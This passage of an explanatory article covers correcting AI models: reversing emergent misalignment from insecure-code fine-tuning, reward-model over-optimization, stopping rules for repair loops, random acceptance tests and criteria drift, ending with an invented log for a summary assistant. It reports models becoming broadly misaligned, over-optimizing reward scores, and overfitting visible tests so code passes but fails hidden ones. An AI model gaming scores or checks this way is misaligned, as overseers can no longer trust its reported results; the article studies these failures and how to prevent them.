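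The team then tried to reverse it by training the insecure-code model on correct answers. They tested it on 44 prompts unrelated to the coding examples:

| Correct examples | Training steps | Misaligned answers afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Secure code | 35 | 0.1%, from one ambiguous answer |
| Health advice | 35 | 0.5% |

Each step used four examples, for a total of 140, although the paper gives the total as 120 in one place and 200 in another. Whichever number is right, a few hundred examples at most undid a broad effect produced by 6,000 examples.

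The repair was less complete than those scores suggest. On a wider set of tests, every kind of bad behavior became less common, but some kinds were still above their original levels after 180 steps. The model trained on health advice also wrote insecure code more often than the one trained on secure code. Correct examples from another field seem to suppress the general bad behavior but leave more of the original fault in place than examples from the same field do. Wang and colleagues caution that light training may not reverse other kinds of misalignment.

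*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) cites two more papers that found ways to realign such models quickly, but Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, question how robust the effect is. They trained Qwen2.5 14B on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. About 40 safe examples seemed to realign the model, and it stayed aligned through the second round of risky training. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when the researchers matched the lengths, risky training could misalign the model again.

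In their abstract, they go further and conclude that rapid realignment largely disappears once lengths match, but the results they describe mainly show that it doesn't last. They tested one model on eight questions, with 50 answers to each, so the finding is more a warning about confounded training data than a measure of how many examples a repair takes. In the complaints example, if every corrected summary is also shorter, the assistant may learn only to be brief.

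Preventing the damage may be easier than repairing it. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only two of 12 open models, both very large. The models usually learned the narrow task first and became misaligned later. Stopping training early avoided the misalignment in most cases and kept over 90% of the performance on the task.

A single score can also hide side effects. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) tracked eight kinds of bad behavior in eight models trained on 13 datasets. Models with similar overall rates often misbehaved in very different ways. The benchmark also measures ability, coherence and refusals, since a model that has become incoherent or refuses everything could look safer without having improved. Even a score of zero can miss changes inside the model. In the OpenAI experiments, training on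 data with just 5% bad examples made an internal feature linked to toxic characters more active, though the model still showed no misalignment on the 44 prompts.

### When a few examples are enough

The OpenAI results make sense if the model could already behave both badly and well. Its original training text included plenty of villains and helpful experts, so a few examples could shift the balance between them. As evidence, the researchers found that strengthening the toxic-character feature inside the original GPT-4o made it misbehave, while weakening it made the misaligned versions behave better. Reinforcement learning with only a score for bad advice also caused broad misalignment in another model, which suggests that the model didn't need examples to show it how to behave badly.

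A simple calculation shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose a model has a good and a bad disposition, and the odds start at 1 to 99 in favor of the bad one. If each training example is k times as likely under the good disposition, an ideal learner multiplies the odds by k after each example:

odds after n examples = (1/99) · kⁿ

With k = 2, 14 examples reverse the odds to better than 99 to 1. With k = 1.05, it takes 189. With k = 1, the examples fit both dispositions equally well, so adding more doesn't help. Real training doesn't follow this formula, but the formula explains why the choice of examples can matter more than the quantity.

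Training can't simply make a disposition more likely if the model doesn't have it to begin with. A handful of examples could bring out a neutral tone if the assistant already knows how to write in one. It can't already know that this company wants order numbers but not customers' names, so each rule like this needs either examples that test it or a written statement. Skills are even harder to teach. Training on more of the expert's laps didn't enable the kart-driving model to recover from mistakes, and training Gemini to copy corrections did little to help it find its own errors.

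Rare exceptions need their own examples too. If the company wants hazards to come first except in letters from its insurers, training on a hundred ordinary letters will only strengthen the general rule. To find out whether she needs examples of a particular type, the manager can train on 20 examples, then 40, then 80, and test each version on new letters. If the scores stop improving while the model still fails on one type of letter, she needs examples of that type.

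### Repeated rounds of reward modeling

Many companies train chatbots on people's preferences, using a preference model (also called a reward model) to score the answers. Because the reward model only approximates those preferences, training can over-optimize for its scores. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that training against a fixed reward model almost always keeps raising its scores, but the answers improve by people's standards only for a while and then often get worse. Scores can become inflated in a similar way within one revision loop, but over-optimization makes the inflation permanent.

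For example, suppose the manager compares summaries of 40 to 100 words and usually prefers the shorter one. A reward model could learn that shorter is always better, and the assistant would then write ten-word summaries, which are shorter than any the manager compared. As in DAgger, the remedy is to have the manager compare the assistant's new summaries, retrain the reward model on those comparisons as well, and train the assistant again.

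*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested such rounds in a simulation, where a separate "gold standard" reward model stood in for human judges. Over-optimization became less severe with each round as the learned reward models got closer to the gold standard, but it never went away. The improvements began to level off after three rounds. The most reliable approach was to restart each round from the original model, which carries over fewer mistakes but limits how far the training can go. The simulation did not include the fatigue and changes of mind that affect human judges, so its results don't show how many rounds a company should run.

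The manager's comparisons should become less informative as the assistant improves. Early on, the assistant's answers differ a lot in quality, and she might pick the better one 90% of the time. Later the differences are subtle, and she might be right only 60% of the time. By the entropy formula for unreliable correctors, each later comparison then carries about one eighteenth as much information. Collecting the same number of comparisons in every round will therefore produce smaller and smaller gains, even if the assistant still has room to improve.

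### Preferences that go in a circle

Preference training can also cycle. Suppose three reviewers rank three styles of summary:

| Reviewer | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Brief | Detailed | Warm |
| Ben | Detailed | Warm | Brief |
| Cara | Warm | Brief | Detailed |

Two of the three reviewers prefer brief to detailed, two prefer detailed to warm, and two prefer warm to brief. Each reviewer is consistent, but the majority's preferences are intransitive, meaning they form a cycle. If each round trains the assistant to beat its current style, it will go from brief to warm to detailed and back to brief. Each new version wins its comparison, so a chart of win rates would show steady progress.

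A reward model that gives each style a single score can't represent this, because the brief style would have to score higher than itself. One solution is to look for a mixture of styles that no style beats more than half the time. Von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that such a mixture exists, and here it is one third of each style.

Training doesn't necessarily find it. Let pᵢ be the share of style i and wᵢ its win rate against the current mixture. A natural update is

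pᵢ ← pᵢ · exp(η wᵢ) / Z

where η sets the size of the step and Z makes the shares add up to 1. One can measure the distance from the even mixture by the average of log(1 / 3pᵢ) over the three styles. Each round changes this distance by

log Σ pᵢ exp(η wᵢ) − η/2

The mixture always ties with itself, so Σ pᵢwᵢ is one half and the first term is at least η/2. The distance therefore never falls. The assistant spirals away from the even mixture unless it starts there or with only one style.

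Averaging the versions from all the rounds solves the problem. With small steps, the average comes as close to the even mixture as one likes, even though the latest version keeps circling. But a company would have to keep all the old versions or train a new model to imitate their average. The other approach adds a pull toward a fixed reference model:

pᵢ ← pᵢ^(1 − ητ) · qᵢ^(ητ) · exp(η wᵢ) / Z

Here qᵢ is the reference model's share of style i and τ is the strength of the pull. With small enough steps, the latest version itself converges, whatever the preferences are. In the example, with an even reference mixture, η = 1 and τ = 0.1, each round removes about 9.5% of a small imbalance. Without the pull, the imbalance would grow by about 0.5% per round. If the reference isn't even, the process settles on a compromise between the mixture that nothing beats and the reference.

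The company may not want this kind of convergence, because an assistant that picks a style at random gives no one the summaries they want. If the manager can find out why the reviewers disagree, she may be able to write a rule instead, such as warm summaries for injuries and brief ones for late parcels.

### Many small edits to one model

Instead of training on examples, an engineer can change a model's weights directly to correct a single fact or response. Each edit may be precise, but the same weights serve many other cases. To see how the damage accumulates, take one layer of a network, which multiplies an input x by a matrix of weights W. To make the layer return v for a particular input k, the smallest change is

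W ← W + (v − Wk)kᵀ / ‖k‖²

The layer now gives exactly v for k. For any other input x, its output moves by

(v − Wk) · (k·x) / ‖k‖²

where W is the matrix before the edit. An input at right angles to k is unaffected, but most inputs overlap with it a little.

Suppose every input has length 1, every edit makes a correction of size 1, and any two inputs overlap by 0.05. One edit then shifts the output for an unrelated case by only 0.05, which a test might not detect. If later edits shift that output in unrelated directions, the total shift grows with the square root of the number of edits. It reaches about 0.5 after 100 edits and 1, the size of a deliberate correction, after 400. If all the edits shift the output in the same direction, it takes only 20 to reach 1. Later edits also shift the outputs that earlier edits corrected, so a corrected fact may become wrong again.

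Better model-editing methods choose changes that have little effect on a sample of ordinary inputs. This protects inputs like those in the sample, but not necessarily unusual ones. Ordinary fine-tuning can also damage existing behavior. Some language models lost accuracy on their original task while their training loss looked stable.

The manager can limit the damage by retraining on every correction so far, as DAgger does, instead of only the latest batch, and by mixing in letters that the assistant already handles well. For a handful of company rules, though, a stored list with checks is often better, because deleting one rule doesn't affect the others.

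## Deciding when to stop and testing that the intended behavior was reached

Every correction loop needs a stopping rule, because stopping too early leaves faults that another round would have fixed, while unnecessary rounds waste money and can break good work. The final version then needs to be tested on cases that were not used to correct it.

### How many rounds usually help

Software tools that send failed code back to a model often allow three or five repairs, usually without explaining why. Kiecker, Reichmann and colleagues (2026), in *Is Three the Magic Number?*, measured what each repair adds. They tested four published tools, one of them in two versions, and a simple loop that imitates a person chatting with a model. The tasks were writing code, writing tests and translating code between programming languages. Each loop ran with three inexpensive models and could make up to ten repairs.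 The table shows the percentage by which each repair raised the number of completed tasks, averaged over the models:

| Loop | Repair 1 | Repair 2 | Repair 3 | Repair 5 | Repair 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple loop | 266.7 | 92.2 | 11.5 | 5.9 | 0.0 |
| INTERVENOR | 6.7 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| CASCADE | 14.3 | 3.1 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| OpenCodeInterpreter | 4.6 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
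| OpenCodeInterpreter, no tests in first prompt | 871.4 | 11.0 | 2.8 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| LDB | 31.7 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.0 |

Kiecker and colleagues conclude that the first three or four repairs bring most of the achievable gain, but the pace varies. Compounding the averages for all ten repairs suggests that after three repairs, INTERVENOR had about 67% of its total gain, the simple loop 77%, and OpenCodeInterpreter without tests 97%.

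The two versions of OpenCodeInterpreter differ only in whether the first prompt includes the tests the code must pass. When the prompt omitted them, the first repair increased the number of successes almost tenfold, because the failure report contained requirements the model had never seen. A first prompt that stated those requirements would have produced much of that gain without a loop.

Other studies of code repair also find that the early rounds produce most of the improvement. Arimbur (2026, *How Many Tries Does It Take?*) let seven models attempt up to four repairs on 421 Python problems, and the first two repairs produced 76% to 95% of the total gain. On one of the study's two problem sets, Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 63.8% of problems before any repair, 86.8% after one, 91.8% after two and 93.8% after four.

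*Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures*, a study presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, found that whether a failed program recovers depends mostly on the task. It tested GPT-4, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, starting from several separate programs for each problem. A failed program was 36 times as likely to recover when another first attempt at the same problem had passed as when all of them had failed. For about 38% of the programs that never recovered, the model repeated the same wrong code for ten attempts, and this share rose to about 49% when it was given the full history.

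Someone considering many rounds of critique can start by asking for a few separate first drafts. If none passes, further rounds are unlikely to help unless the corrections contain something new.

### Why a limit of three rounds doesn't suit every loop

Stronger models can keep improving for longer on hard problems. In *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops*, Zhang and Kothari (2026) used 32 programming problems that models had failed most often. Two models trained to reason kept improving over ten attempts, while two without that training mostly leveled off after one or two attempts. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 solved none of the problems on its first attempt. In trial runs to choose its settings, it solved up to 68.8% within ten attempts, and the median problem took four.

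In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), a small Qwen model failed 266 tasks on its first attempt and fixed only 20 of them within four rounds of repair. The first round fixed 14 of those 20, or 70% of the gain by the usual measure, but 246 tasks remained unsolved after all four and needed something other than more rounds.

Repair success also depends on the type of fault. In Arimbur's tests, models repaired about 77% of errors caused by undefined names but only about 45% of errors where the program ran and gave a wrong answer. Zhang and Kothari found that programs that were too slow rarely improved, probably because they needed a different algorithm. A loop will finish sooner if most of the faults are simple.

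All these studies count a problem as solved once any attempt passes, and the loop then stops revising it, so the number of solved problems can't fall. A loop that revises every complaint summary can make good summaries worse, so by the break-even rule, even its first round can do harm.

### Comparing stopping rules

| Stop when | What the rule requires | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Every check passes | Checks for all the requirements | It accepts faults that nobody checks for |
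| Several rounds bring no progress | A score for each round | Bad luck looks like a lack of progress |
| The edits become small | Only the successive drafts | A wrong answer can be stable |
| The expected gain is below the cost | Estimates of both | The estimates may not fit the current cases |

Stopping when every check passes is the best rule if the checks are good, but the loop also needs a limit on the number of rounds because some cases never pass.

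For the second rule, it is better to judge progress on a batch of cases than on one. Suppose each round has a 20% chance of fixing a given summary. Three rounds in a row will fail 51% of the time, so giving up after three would often be premature. If a round fixes none of 20 summaries, bad luck is an unlikely explanation, because a 20% chance per summary would produce that result only about 1% of the time.

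Wu and colleagues suggest the third rule for polishing text, based on the approximate fixed points in their abstracts. Shrivastava (2026), in *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops*, compared it with other rules on identical drafts. A small model answered 60 questions and revised each answer until there were six drafts, and the same model scored them. These results are relative to always using the sixth draft:

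| Rule | Average number of drafts | Change in tokens used | Change in score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after two small changes in meaning | 3.9 | −38% | −0.004 |
| Wait for the critic's approval | 6.0 | 0% | 0.000 |
| Always keep the first draft | 1.0 | −86% | +0.030 |
| Score every draft and stop when the score doesn't rise | 2.4 | +129% | −0.004 |
| Pick the highest-scoring draft in hindsight | 2.7 | +170% | +0.115 |

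The fourth rule also stopped for small changes or approval. Stopping after small changes saved tokens without a detectable loss, but so did skipping revision. Since revision did no good on this task, the result is weak evidence that the rule can detect a finished answer. Shrivastava concludes that choosing the best draft matters more than choosing when to stop. The gain of 0.115 from choosing the best draft is probably an overestimate, because the same noisy scores were used to pick the draft and to grade it, but it is still a good reason to keep every version.

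A model can also decide when to stop. In *TUMIX* (2025), several agents revise their answers after seeing one another's. Asking a model, after at least two rounds, whether to stop gave nearly the same performance with 49% of the compute.

Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2026), in *Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models*, work out the fourth rule mathematically. Let x be the score of the best version so far, g(x) the value of accepting it, and c the cost of another round. With k rounds done, the value of the best decision is

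V_k(x) = max { g(x), −c + E[V_{k+1}(x′)] }

where x′ is the best score after the next round and E is the average over what the model might produce. The first term is the value of stopping and the second is the value of continuing. Starting from the last round allowed and working backwards gives the best decision at every point.

They measured these quantities for three models that made code more efficient over ten rounds. Most of the improvement came in the first three or four, and the expected gain shrank as the score rose. If that holds and the loop always keeps its best version, a round that isn't worth its cost now won't be worth it later either. It is then enough to look one round ahead and stop when

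E[g(x′)] − g(x) ≤ c

Suppose fixing a bad summary by hand costs $2, and running another round and checking the result costs 10 cents. Another round is then worth running if it has more than a 5% chance of fixing the summary. In the earlier example, where half the errors were easy to fix and half were impossible, the chances were 30%, 17% and 8% in the first three rounds and would be 3.6% in the fourth, so the loop should stop after three. If an uncorrected summary costs $20 because it may hide an injury, the threshold falls to 0.5% and six rounds are worth running. If the loop can also break good summaries, that loss has to be subtracted from the expected gain.

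### Random tests in place of an all-knowing corrector

The theory of counterexamples requires the corrector to confirm that all of a learner's behavior is correct, which no manager can do for an assistant. Angluin acknowledged this problem in 1988 and proposed a substitute that only requires judging single cases. The corrector draws cases at random from those the learner will face and checks the learner's answers. Any mistake serves as a counterexample, and if there are none, the corrector accepts the current version.

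Suppose the company will tolerate an error rate of up to ε and wants at most a probability δ of ever accepting a version that is worse than that. The number of cases to test for the i-th version, as *Example-Free Learning of Regular Languages with Prefix Queries* (2025) also sets out, is

q_i = (1/ε) · (ln(1/δ) + i ln 2), rounded up

With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this is 369 cases for the first version and 993 for the tenth.

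The proof is short. A version with an error rate above ε gets a random case right with probability less than 1 − ε, so it gets q_i independent cases right with probability at most

(1 − ε)^(q_i) ≤ e^(−ε q_i) ≤ δ / 2^i

The number of cases grows because every new version is another chance for a bad one to pass by luck. The first test has a 2.5% chance of accepting a bad version, the second 1.25%, the third about 0.6%, and so on. These chances add up to no more than 5%, however many versions there are. Each test needs about 69 more cases than the one before, but a version with many faults fails long before the end of its test. A manager who commits in advance to at most ten tests can instead use (1/ε) ln(10/δ) = 530 cases for each.

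Accepting a small error rate can greatly reduce the number of rounds. With exactly one banned word among 1,024, an obstructive corrector could force 1,023 rounds. Angluin shows that the number of random cases needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of possible targets. A common banned word soon appears among the cases, and missing a rare one causes few errors. Braverman and colleagues also let the corrector accept a good enough version before the learner finds the exact target.

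Because Angluin's test allows no mistakes, it often rejects acceptable versions. An assistant with a true error rate of 0.2% would get all 369 cases right only 48% of the time. When only one version is being tested, the manager can use about 775 cases and allow up to three mistakes, which gives the same 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%. The assistant with a 0.2% error rate would pass that test about 93% of the time.

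### Keeping the test separate from the corrections

The proof holds only if nobody used the test cases to produce the version being tested. An assistant that had memorized the right summaries of 369 letters would pass a test on those letters and might fail on the next one. *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (2025) gives a milder example from real software. A loop revised 220 pieces of code that had failed a set of model-written tests, and 22 of them then passed. However, 14 of those 22 failed a separate set of hidden tests. Telling the model only whether its code had passed, without showing it the tests, didn't eliminate this overfitting.

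The same thing happens when a person reads the failures. If a letter in the final test leads the manager to add a rule, that letter has become a correction, and the next version needs to be tested on new letters. She can keep the old ones to check for regressions.

Random tests can also miss rare failures. Suppose one letter in 500 mentions a safety hazard and the assistant mishandles every such letter. Its other summaries are perfect, so its error rate is 0.2%, well within the limit, and it will pass the 369-case test about half the time. The test measures only how often faults occur, not how much harm they do, so rare, serious cases need a separate test.

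Adding a few well-chosen cases can help a test catch many more errors. *Accepted but Wrong* (2026) studied repairs to programs broken by a change in software they relied on. Tests on typical inputs accepted 41.0% of the wrong repairs. Adding one unusual input, based on the notes describing the change, cut this to 6.5%, and the tests still rejected only 1.0% of the right repairs. Because these inputs were chosen deliberately, they can't be used to estimate the overall error rate, so a final test should also include random cases.

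The result applies only to letters like those in the sample. If the company starts selling electric heaters, hazards may become more common and take new forms. The result also doesn't apply after a change to the model or its instructions.

### When the standard changes during grading

The test also depends on the manager knowing what counts as right, but people often work this out while grading. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues called this criteria drift in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024). They observed nine practitioners grading a model's output and turning their criteria into automatic checks. The model had to extract the names of people, companies and other entities from tweets.

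Some participants added criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and some also reinterpreted existing criteria. Two participants first required every extracted item to be a proper noun, but after seeing how much the outputs varied, they wanted to require it only of most items. One of the two also gave some outputs bad grades just to stay consistent with earlier grades. Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would have settled the criteria, because people were adapting them to whatever the model produced, but the sessions were too short to test this.

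Later studies find both useful learning and signs of distraction. In *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026), a participant scoring medical cases with a criterion for blood loss added the patient's age after noticing that losing blood is more serious for a child. Once participants had confirmed their criteria, they used them as reference points for later changes. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) reports that some kinds of criteria became less common after people saw outputs, possibly because the examples narrowed their attention, and asks how much of the drift in criteria is real and how much is a reaction to those particular outputs.

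The medical participant learned something about the task, and the reason for the new criterion would hold whichever model wrote the output. The change from all proper nouns to most of them is harder to judge. If the extracted names feed a rough count of popular topics, a few stray words do no harm and the first criterion was too strict. But if the system sends a message to every company on the list, each mistake still matters, and the new criterion only makes the model look better. A manager can ask whether her reason for changing a criterion comes from how staff use the summaries or only from what the assistant can do, and whether she would accept the same fault from a colleague.

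Regrading shows how much a change in the standard affects the results. Suppose the manager has kept the summaries from two versions and grades both under the old and new standards:

| | Right under the old standard | Right under the new standard |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | 60% | 78% |
| Latest version | 70% | 85% |

The assistant improved by 7 points under the new standard, or 10 under the old one. Comparing the earlier version's original grade with the latest version's new one gives an apparent gain of 25 points, and the rest of that gain comes from the new standard being easier. It helps if the manager regrades without seeing which version wrote each summary.

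The record of each change to the standard should include a version number, the date, the case that prompted it, the reason, and whether it makes the standard stricter or looser. Before adopting a new rule, the manager should apply it to a range of old summaries. In *ValiAssist* (2026), instructors reviewing feedback on students' programs hesitated to apply a criterion widely because they couldn't tell whether it would work beyond the case that prompted it.

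The model shouldn't be able to change the standard its work is tested against. Chen and Cheng (2026), in *A Design Theory for AI-Assisted Software Development*, propose two loops. In the inner loop, the model repairs code against checks it can't alter. In the outer loop, people revise the checks, and every defect that slips through leads to a new check, a corrected one or an explicit decision. Their evidence comes from building their own software, and they didn't compare their approach with others.

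The manager has to settle the standard before the final test. If she changes a rule because of a test letter, she can't also use that letter as an independent test of the new rule.

### A complete log for the ten-rule assistant

In this invented log, the manager works with 100 letters, 20 of which mention a safety hazard. A summary counts as right only if it follows every rule. Each correction goes into a stored list of rules with checks, and the assistant then summarizes all 100 letters again. With the first version, six of the 100 summaries are right.

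| Round | Correction | Wrong summaries fixed | Right summaries broken | Right afterwards | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Leave out the customer's name and the suggested next step | 43 of 94 | 0 of 6 | 49 | Keep |
| 2 | Put any safety hazard in the first sentence | 16 of 51 | 1 of 49 | 64 | Keep |
| 3 | Stay under 60 words | 12 of 36 | 17 of 64 | 59 | Roll back to version 2 |
| 4 | Stay under 60 words by cutting background, and keep the order number, remedy and hazard | 31 of 36 | 1 of 64 | 94 | Keep |
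| 5 | Leave out the names of everyone mentioned in the letter | 8 of 10 | 0 of 90 | 98 | Keep |
| 6 | List the exact faults in the last two summaries | 0 of 2 | 0 of 98 | 98 | Stop |

Round 3 broke five more summaries than it fixed, which could be chance. But 14 of the 17 broken summaries had lost the order number, so the manager can see what went wrong. She returns to version 2 and rewrites the correction to say what the assistant must keep.

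After round 4, she notices a summary that names a customer's daughter. Rule 3 mentions only the customer, but its purpose is privacy, so she extends it to everyone in the letter and records this stricter standard as standard 2. She then regrades the summaries, which lowers version 2 from 64 to 61 and version 4 from 94 to 90. Round 5 therefore starts with version 4's ten wrong summaries.

In round 6, the same two summaries fail again. Both letters come from shops that list more than 30 faulty orders, and the manager finds that the product names and order numbers alone take up more than 60 words. No further round can satisfy all the rules, so she stops. She decides that staff will summarize any letter about more than ten orders, and records this as standard 3, which is narrower. She keeps version 5, which summarizes the other 98 letters correctly.

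Staff can always open the original letter, so the manager accepts an error rate of up to 3% and sets δ to 5%. By Angluin's formula, the first final test needs 123 letters, which she draws at random from recent mail she hasn't used before. Version 5 fails on the 88th letter, where the customer complains about two orders but the summary gives only one order number.

In round 7, she makes the last correction by telling the assistant to give the number of every order the customer complains about. She checks the new version on the 98 working letters and the 88 test letters she has read, and it fixes the failure without causing new ones.

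*The second final test.* Testing this version takes 147 fresh letters, and the assistant gets them all right. The manager then searches the archive for unused letters that mention hazards. This is the first separate test of hazards, so 74 letters are enough for a limit of 5%, and the assistant gets all of those right too. The manager can be at least 95% confident in each result and at least 90% confident in both together.

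She starts using the assistant with the tested list of rules. Even within the 5% limit, it could mishandle one hazard letter in 20, so staff still read the original whenever a search finds words such as "burn" or "injury". She also grades 50 new summaries each month and will repeat the final test if the model, the rules or the company's products change.
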